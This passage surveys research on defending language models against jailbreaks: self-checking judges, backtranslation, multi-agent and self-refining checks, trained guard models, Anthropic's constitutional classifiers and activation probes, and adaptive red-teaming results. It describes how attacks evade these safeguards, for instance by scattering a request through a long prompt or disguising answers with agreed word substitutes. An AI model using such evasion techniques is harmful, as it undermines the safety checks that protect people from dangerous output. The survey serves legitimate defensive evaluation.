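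These figures come from 484 hand-checked harmful responses and 552 harmless ones. The researchers set the threshold on the same data, so an operator choosing it in advance might get somewhat worse results. With Llama 2 or Claude 2.1 as the judge, PARDEN also beat the yes-or-no question in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset.

One method asks a model to repeat a response and treats a refusal as a sign that the response is harmful. This failed when Mistral 7B was the judge, because Mistral would repeat almost anything. In most of the tests, catching 90% of harmful responses meant also flagging every harmless one. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because the method needs a model that refuses to write harmful text.

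Even a well-aligned judge can miss text that is harmful only because of its purpose. When asked for a review that would manipulate a product's ratings, the model wrote a glowing five-star review, and PARDEN repeated it without refusing. The researchers question whether this should count as a failure, since a user could get the same review by claiming to be a happy customer. Someone who wants a phishing email could likewise ask for a bank's security notice. Checking the request too would catch users who are open about their purpose, but it would nearly double the false positives. Only 4 of the researchers' 520 requests were of this kind, so they did not think the extra check was worthwhile for their data.

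### Working back to the request

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the response to reconstruct the request. The name is easy to misread. In machine translation, back-translation means translating a text into another language and back again, but this defence involves no translation between languages. It works backwards from an answer to the question that might have produced it:

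1. The model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the system returns a standard refusal and stops.
2. A language model reads only the response and guesses what the user asked for. If several requests would fit, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The system sends the guess to the original model as a new request.
4. If the model refuses this request, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original response.

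In one example, a jailbreak cast GPT-3.5 as a criminal mastermind planning a heist, and it wrote a plan. The second model guessed from the plan that the user wanted to "steal from a high-value target". GPT-3.5 refused that plain request, so the system withheld the plan.

A bad guess can lead to a harmless answer being refused, so the system also checks that the guess $S'$ fits the response $O$. It calculates the average log-probability of the response's first $N$ tokens, given the guess:

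$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(O_i \mid S', O_1, \ldots, O_{i-1}).$$

The researchers used 150 tokens and ignored the guess if $\ell$ fell below −2, or a typical token probability of about 14%. On Vicuna, this raised the average MT-Bench score from 6.11 to 6.34 without letting more attacks through, compared with 6.80 for the undefended model.

The table gives attack success as a share of 50 AdvBench requests. For the direct rating, the model scored the harmfulness of its own response from 1 to 10. The last column shows the in-context defence with one refusal. The PAP attack rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. In the rows marked "aware", PAIR developed its prompts against the defended system.

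| Attack | Model | No defence | Direct rating | Backtranslation | One refusal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 34% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR, aware | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 70% | 2% | 36% |
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 68% | 6% | 30% |
| PAIR, aware | Vicuna-13B | 92% | 94% | 44% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 96% | 88% | 4% | 78% |

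This is a rare direct comparison between demonstrations and a response check. In these tests, the single demonstrated refusal did at least as well as backtranslation on GPT-3.5, but backtranslation did far better on Vicuna, possibly because it only needs the model to refuse a plainly worded request, which Vicuna usually does. The demonstration has to make the model refuse while the jailbreak is still in the prompt.

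Backtranslation beat the direct rating in every row, but the comparison is not very fair for Vicuna. Vicuna and Llama 2 rated most harmless responses as unethical or illegal, so the researchers had to set the threshold at the maximum score of 10 for both. Llama 2 did much better with the yes-or-no question that Phute and colleagues used, although they tested a smaller version of the model on easier responses. How well a model judges harm seems to depend heavily on how the operator asks.

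Backtranslation typically fails by guessing the wrong prompt. If the guess misses the harmful purpose, the response gets through, which Wang, Bai and colleagues expect to happen with responses in cipher. The user gets a needless refusal if the guessed prompt seems more harmful than the real one. The program also recognises refusals by searching for phrases, including "illegal" and "Hello!", so it can withhold a harmless answer that contains one.

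### Dividing the judgement among several agents

Smaller models may struggle to follow a long set of instructions for judging a text. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the task among agents, which here are instances of a language model with different instructions. One agent works out the purpose of the response, another guesses the requests that could have led to it, and a third gives the verdict. A coordinator passes messages between them. *AutoDefense* withholds the user's prompt from all the agents, in case it contains a jailbreak that would work on them too.

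They tested the system on 1,950 responses from GPT-3.5 to 390 harmful questions, all asked using the same jailbreak. The agents were instances of Llama 2 13B. The attack success rates are shares of those 1,950 responses.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| LLM Self Defense | 43.6% |
| One agent | 9.4% |
| Three agents | 8.0% |

The abstract reports a fall from 55.7% to 8.0% with three agents, but a single agent achieves nearly all of that reduction. Splitting the work among three agents stopped only about 29 more responses out of 1,950. The single agent was given the same analysis to do, a written content policy and a worked example. Some or all of these seem to matter more than the number of agents.

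LLM Self Defense did far worse in this test than in its own paper. The harmful responses here came from a wider range of questions and weren't selected for being explicitly harmful. The result therefore better indicates how well simply asking a model whether a response is harmful would work in practice, at least against this one jailbreak.

The weakness of AutoDefense is false positives, especially with small models. When its agents ran on Llama 2 7B, it blocked 37.3% of harmless responses. Adding Llama Guard, a trained guard model, as a fourth agent cut this to 6.8%.

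Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 as the agents and added two more jailbreaks. They found that systems with several agents missed fewer harmful responses than a single agent, but blocked more harmless ones and cost more to run. The size of the benefit varied by jailbreak. They treated a stronger language model's labels as correct, so some apparent errors may be that model's mistakes.

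### Revising instead of blocking

A flat refusal is of no use to someone whose harmless question has triggered the check. Kim and Cho (2025), in *Break the Breakout*, have the model rewrite the response instead, a process known as self-refinement:

1. The model answers the prompt, and a trained classifier scores the response for harm.
2. If the score is too high, the model writes a short criticism of what is wrong with the response.
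3. The model uses the criticism to write a new version, which should explain the refusal and offer a harmless alternative.
4. The classifier scores the new version, and the process repeats until a version passes or the system reaches a set limit.

The researchers tested this on open models with little safety training, using 2,623 responses to jailbreaks for each model. On Starling-7B, one round of rewriting cut the share of harmful responses from 74.1% to 2.0%. The in-context defence cut it only to 55.0%, and the self-reminder only to 48.8%. On Zephyr-7B, rewriting cut the share from 79.7% to 5.3%.

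When rewriting failed, the criticism was usually correct but the new version was still harmful. Unlike a judge in a new conversation, the rewriting model still has the original prompt in its context, and it sometimes followed the jailbreak's instructions again. Kim and Cho presented the prompt and the first response as data in JSON, a standard format for structured information. This made the model less likely to treat the prompt as instructions, and the rates fell to 0.5% on Starling and 1.8% on Zephyr.

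The low rates depend on a classifier that is used both to select responses for rewriting and to score the final versions as harmful or safe. If it misses a harmful response, that response is not rewritten and counts as safe. The other defences did not use the classifier while they were running, so the comparison favours self-refinement. Using a different judge for the final scoring would have been fairer.

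The researchers measured helpfulness only on safe responses to jailbreaks, so it is unclear how the process affects answers to ordinary questions. The instructions tell the model to start every rewrite with a refusal. If the classifier wrongly flagged an answer about descaling a kettle, the user would probably still get a refusal, though it might be more polite.

### Giving the judge examples

An operator could combine demonstrations with self-examination by showing the judge a few texts labelled harmful or harmless before the response. Phute and colleagues suggested this in 2023 as future work. Some later systems include examples, but none of these studies measured whether labelled examples make a judge more accurate.

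Wit and Pang reproduce the prompt for AutoDefense's single agent. It contains one labelled example, which consists of a list of tools for cutting down a stop sign, the verdict "INVALID" and an explanation. Zeng and colleagues included examples to show the agents how to format their answers. They did not report results for the single agent without the example, so how much the example contributed to the fall to 9.4% is unknown.

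Zhang and colleagues tested PARDEN with and without examples, but their examples are harmless texts for the model to repeat, such as the opening of a reply about wine. They teach the model how to do the copying task and contain no information about what counts as harm. The effect was measured by the area under the curve, the probability that the check ranks a random harmful response as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The examples raised this from 0.76 to 0.94 with copies of five tokens, but only from 0.94 to 0.95 with full copies.

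Labelled examples could also make a judge worse. A single example with the verdict "harmful" might lead it to flag more responses of every kind, much as two refusals made a medical model decline nearly a third of harmless questions. A useful experiment would give the same judge no examples, only harmful ones, or a mixture, and measure its errors on both harmful and harmless responses. It should also vary the order of the examples, since the last one before the response may influence the verdict most.

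## Classifiers trained to read responses

A guard model is trained on labelled examples to detect harmful responses, while a prompted judge relies only on what it learned about harm in general training. The guard model can be much smaller than the model it protects, and it outputs a few words or a single score.

### Open guard models

Meta released Llama Guard, one of the first widely used open guard models, in 2023. Meta built it by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on prompts and responses that people had labelled. Its input is a template containing a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply. Llama Guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories that apply. The first version had six categories, including criminal planning and self-harm, and Llama Guard 3 has 14.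 An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can use the probability of the word "unsafe" instead of the written verdict.

Later guard models work in much the same way but differ in their labels and output. Google's ShieldGemma outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether a text breaks a given rule. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content that only some operators would allow.

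A model trained on labels that follow one policy may do badly under another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the operator's policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI tested it on two public collections of labelled text using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The smaller version scored 82.9% and 79.9%, compared with 78.7% and 75.9% for the general-purpose model of the same size. The larger version did no better. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform it, and that the reasoning can take a lot of time and computation.

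### How guard models did on unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. Each test gave the model a single user message to allow or block, with no response to check, so the results show how well guard models filter requests and are only indirect evidence of how well they check responses.

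Most of the prompts came from public collections. The 145 new ones avoided openly harmful wording and presented their requests as business, research or security work. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Guard model | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
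| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.9% | 32.2% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Young concludes that all the models did much worse on new prompts, perhaps because the public ones were in the training data. But about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that allows nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public prompts than on the new ones, even if it treats harmful prompts the same in both groups.

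Based on Young's totals, Llama Guard 3 8B blocked about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 20% of the harmful new ones, so almost all of its apparent drop comes from the different mix of prompts in the two sets. Qwen3Guard did perform worse on the new prompts, blocking about 91% of the harmful public ones and 30% of the harmful new ones.

Even the drop for Qwen3Guard depends on Young's labels. One of the new prompts is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a security trainee might ask. Young's annotators agreed closely about which prompts a guard should refuse, but an operator could reasonably disagree with them. A check on the response would have more evidence here, because the answer would either contain something harmful or not.

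Scores on public prompts may also be low because some of the prompts contain no harmful request. Around 700 of them came from collections of jailbreaks, many of which are role-play templates. A template with no harmful request may not fall into any of Llama Guard's hazard categories, yet Young counts allowing it as an error.

Two of the guard models, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, answered the prompt instead of giving a classification in 11.1% and 13.6% of cases, respectively. Users would not normally see this text, but the system would have no verdict and would need a rule for what to do next. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, for example, blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so its output for the other 38% or so was apparently neither a clear yes nor a clear no. A system that blocked whenever the verdict was missing would have stopped about 87% of the harmful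 prompts, but also about a third of the harmless ones.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic wanted a guard for the narrower purpose of stopping people from using its models to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. A single leaked answer is less useful to a novice who needs help with every stage of a long technical process and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

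The method starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers then turned the list into training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses.
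2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so the classifier sees the same content in many forms.
3. The same kind of model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text to keep false positives down.

If a new danger appears, developers can add it to the constitution and generate new data without waiting for people to collect and label real examples. The constitution should also describe what is permitted, because this gives the classifier harmless examples that are similar to the forbidden ones.

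The first system had two classifiers. One read the prompt before the model answered. The other read only the response and scored it after every token, so the system could stop the response partway through. This is called streaming. A streaming check lets users read the response as the model writes it, whereas self-examination makes them wait until the judge has read the whole response. However, users may already have seen part of a response by the time a streaming check stops it.

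Training a streaming classifier is awkward because the labels apply to whole responses, while the classifier has to make a prediction after each token. For a response with tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_T$ and label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), Sharma and colleagues used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

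$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling.

If $z_s$ is the classifier's raw score after token $s$ and $\sigma$ is the function that converts it to a probability, the prediction after token $T'$ is

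$$p = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{s \le T'} \sigma(z_s).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so at first each token counts separately and training is stable. The weight rises until it reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, and from then on the prediction is the highest probability so far. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system is used, where one high score stops the response and a later low score cannot restart it.

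### Testing the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They knew how the system was built and learned which of their submitted answers had passed, so this was an adaptive evaluation with human attackers.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine did for more than six questions. No report matched the unguarded model's level of detail on more than five. Many of the better reports relied on questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, or on very long answers that gained marks from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that attackers mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers.

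One report did seem to succeed on every question, but this was because a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for it to be deployed. A filter that rejected 44% of queries at random would have stopped far fewer attacks, but the high refusal rate still makes it hard to apply the red-teaming result to a system that people could use.

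The researchers then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different parts of the defence switched on. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% with safety training alone. Success rates were low even without a defence because attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, stopping about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed.

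An improved version refused far fewer harmless requests. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to less than 5%, and these included attacks unlike those in its training data. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues report only static, automated tests of this practical version. Their adaptive evaluation was of the earlier version, which was impractical to use.

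The comparison also included three prompted classifiers, one of which had 32 labelled examples in its prompt. Although the trained classifiers were built on a smaller model, they allowed fewer successful attacks and caused fewer refusals than all three, and they used less compute. Putting labelled examples in the prompt did not work as well as training, at least on this subject.

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, but Young found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 were more accurate overall. These results may not conflict, because Sharma and colleagues used the same data for five sizes of model, whereas the guard models in Young's test may differ in more than size. The smaller Llama Guard also blocked more than a third of harmless prompts, while the larger one blocked fewer than 3%.

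### Why the response alone is not enough

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's first design. One scatters a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt, so that the input classifier never reads it in one piece. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using agreed substitutes for certain words. The result can look like a harmless text on another subject to a classifier that reads only the response, although its meaning is clear to anyone who has also read the prompt.

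These disguises make the model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49.0% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks is concerning because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The redesign replaces both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt that produced it. It reads the prompt first and then checks the response in small batches as the model writes. The researchers extended the kind of classifier they had already trained for prompts to cover the response as well, so they did not need a new training method. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair, mainly because a larger model now checked the output.

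Brown and colleagues found that misleading text in the request can fool a prompted judge that reads it. An exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the response, could in principle be fooled the same way. However, the attacker has to find a prompt that disguises the answer without making the disguise obvious to the classifier.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the full exchange classifier on all of them is wasteful. The next version was a cascade, in which a small classifier checked every exchange and passed anything suspicious to a larger one, which determined whether to block it. The small classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm triggered a second check rather than a refusal. But the larger classifier never received anything the small one missed, so the researchers set the small one's threshold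 to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second, so for every 100 exchanges the first stage cost about 33 units and the second about 10. Roughly 77% of the money still went on screening harmless conversations.

The full cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this reduction came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated second-stage classifier used three times less compute even on its own. The two-stage arrangement reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

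### Reading the model's own activations

Cunningham and colleagues further reduced the compute needed for the first stage by replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe uses activations that the model has already computed while writing the response, which represent what the text is about. It converts a weighted sum of these activations into a harm score. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe this way, because it requires access to the activations.

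Let $\psi_t$ be the model's activations at token $t$, collected from all its layers. The probe's raw score is

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b,$$

and the probability of harm is $\sigma(z_t)$. Training sets only the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. By the researchers' estimate for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

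A simple probe tends to react to single words. If a chemistry student's harmless answer contains one alarming term, the score might jump for that token and stop the response. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over the last $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

They used a window of 16 tokens. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. When running, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which gives the most weight to recent tokens and needs only one stored number.

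The other change deals with the labelling problem from the first version. Suppose two responses start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. An ordinary loss pushes the probe towards "harmful" on that paragraph in one case and "harmless" in the other, so it learns to predict about 50% for text that is perfectly innocent. The new loss gives each position a weight:

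$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

Positions with high scores get most of the weight. The constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favors them. If an exchange had only three positions, with smoothed scores of −3, 0 and 3, their weights would be about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%.

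In a harmful exchange, these weights let the probe give the innocent opening a low score with almost no increase in the training loss, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the same weights make a single high score increase the loss sharply, which is appropriate when one false alarm cuts off the response. Weighting by the size of the score regardless of sign would not work, because it would penalize strongly negative scores on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

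The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the larger one. When it used activations from all layers, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. Leaving out the averaging, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe worse. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

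Combining the probe with the larger classifier gave the best results. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two separate classifiers, perhaps because the probe works from the protected model's representation of the text. The researchers chose the mixing weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the combination's results, though equal weights did almost as well.

### The four systems compared

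In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The table compares it with the earlier versions. Compute is relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first design, not to the compute used by the model being protected. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

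| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand red-teaming queries | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, which is plausible given how it works.

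Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. All these rates are very low, but they are averages over all users and do not show how often a biologist or chemist is refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so the false refusal rate could be lower.

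The evidence on robustness is the hardest to interpret. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is a good result for a practical system, and much better evidence than a fixed set of old prompts could give.

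But the counts are too small to rank the four systems. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first one in the table, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats the queries as independent attempts even though a red-teamer may send hundreds of variations on one idea. Combining the three redesigned systems gives a firmer comparison. Together they had eight serious vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for separate classifiers.

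The conditions changed between tests as well:

- Protected model. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers expect this to matter little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is.
- Questions. Before testing the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions. Sharma and colleagues had found that the easiest of their questions fell to more than 30 reports and the hardest to four, so a different set could easily change the results.
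- Help and rewards. Red-teamers working on the last two systems received sample questions with the marking criteria, which should have made attacks easier. They also earned more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, which may have changed what they looked for.

The strongest reason for caution is that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found several universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although bounty hunters had found none. The red-teamers used automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention these jailbreaks in a footnote and give no result for a comparable attack on the final system. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore good evidence that a system will stop most people, but weaker evidence that it will stop a skilled team with time and automated tools.

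### What companies run now

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were using classifiers with their most capable models, mainly for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Not all of these classifiers read responses, and the companies' public documents describe them in less detail than the research papers do.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A user whose harmless question was flagged still got a useful reply, so a false alarm did less damage than a refusal would have. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries in the research paper. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a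 session can include many queries, but the difference suggests a much more sensitive system.

Users noticed. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive, with examples of them spreading online soon after the release. Anthropic has since adjusted both:

- Cybersecurity. In July, Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls in more than 99% of cases. This figure is for one known technique, so it is a static result. The safeguards sort requests into those to allow, monitor or block, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Monitoring gives Anthropic an option for requests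 that are worth recording but too often legitimate to block.
- Biology. In August, Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Work in virology and toxicology that could also serve to cause harm remained off limits.

Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards meant to block the same risky "exchanges" as before, but with more room for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The current version, Fable 5.2, has strong safeguards in both cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in either field to apply for Mythos, the same model under a different access arrangement. Checking who the user is can distinguish a defender from an attacker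 when both ask for exactly the same thing, which no classifier can do from the text alone.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists several layers of defense: model alignment, sandboxing (keeping a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The company's earlier systems for biology used a cascade with a different first step from Anthropic's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first classifier detected only whether the conversation was about biology, and a second one that used more compute then checked for harm. A topic filter is hard to fool with a harmless tone, but it sends all biology conversations to the second stage, including students' homework questions.

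SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's model with its biology classifiers on and off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. The versions with full production safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. The classifiers had made up for a gap in the early version's training, which testers found only because they could test the model with the classifiers off.

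These deployed systems cover a narrow range of subjects. A classifier built for weapons or serious cyberattacks may not flag a phishing email, so a company whose chatbot might write one would need a guard model with a category for fraud, or a classifier trained on the company's own rules.

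## How the defences hold up when attackers try again

Most tests of demonstrations and self-examination used prompts that the attacker could not revise. Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much difference revision makes by running the same defences on a fixed benchmark and then against an attacker with ten attempts at each harmful request.

### Ten attempts at each request

The defended models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open chat models, and the requests came from 300 HarmBench behaviours. Another open model, Mistral-7B, played the attacker because it declined that role less often than the other two. For each behaviour:

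1. Mistral read a description of the behaviour and wrote a prompt to elicit it.
2. The defended model answered, and the defence could block the answer as it would for any user.
3. A HarmBench classifier judged whether the released response was an example of the behaviour.
4. If it was not, Mistral read the response and tried again. The attack ended at the first success or after ten attempts.

The attacker could not see the target model's weights or system prompt, and was not told which defence was running. The researchers also had to instruct Mistral to keep to its goal. Otherwise, it would turn a request to argue for something into a request to argue against it, which the target model would readily answer.

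Three defences were tested against attackers who try again. The self-reminder adds a note after the user's message that tells the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything between them as data, not instructions. The layered defence uses both and also has the same model judge the response.

All the prompt-side defences were instructions without demonstrations, so the study does not show how well the in-context defence would work. The rates below are shares of the 300 behaviours, and the same classifier judged every response.

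| Model | Defence | Fixed prompts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen | Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama | None | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama | Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Llama | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but it also caused more false refusals. On Qwen, the attacker still succeeded on nearly half the behaviours. On Llama, the layered defence's lead over the self-reminder was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.10).

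Other researchers have also found that defences do worse against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers prompt injection, a related problem in which the harmful instructions come from a document or tool instead of the user. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

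The closest evidence on the in-context defence is the white-box test in which AutoDAN still succeeded on four out of five requests to Vicuna. SafeEnd was not tested against an attacker who knew its refusal.

### How the fixed test misranked two defences

With fixed prompts on Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder scored almost the same, at 7.0% and 8.0% (lower is better). When attackers had ten attempts, spotlighting failed on nearly twice as many behaviours as the self-reminder, so an operator who chose by the fixed-prompt score would have picked the weaker defence.

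Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a persistent attacker can persuade a model to stop treating the message as data, while a plain statement of the model's safety obligations gives the attacker less to argue against. This may be right for Llama, but the same reasoning should apply to Qwen, where the two defences did about equally badly.

Some defences also lowered attack success on the fixed test despite having little reason to work. The researchers tried four techniques designed to counter instructions hidden in documents, including one that pretends to delete the user's message and then repeats it. On Llama, these cut attack success from 21.7% to between 12.3% and 16.3%. Perhaps any odd text around a request makes Llama more cautious on the first try. Only one technique helped on Qwen, and none was tested against the adaptive attacker.

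### What the response check adds

The researchers used the blocked responses they had saved to calculate the check's effect on the fixed prompts. Adding the check to the two instructions lowered the attack success rate from 18.3% to 9.7% on Qwen and from 6.0% to 4.0% on Llama.

The check stopped 26 of Qwen's 55 harmful responses and 6 of Llama's 18. Both rates are far below the 98% or more that Phute and colleagues found for self-examination with the question placed last. Their examples included hand-picked, explicitly harmful text, while these responses came from prompts that had already got past two instructions.

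Adding the reminder helped much less than adding the response check. Spotlighting alone allowed 20.3% on Qwen and 7.0% on Llama, and the reminder improved this by two points on one model and one on the other. Both instructions depend on the model obeying them while it reads the attacker's message, so a prompt that gets it to ignore one may well get it to ignore the other. The response check runs in a conversation without the attacker's message, and fails instead when the model does not recognise its own answer as harmful.

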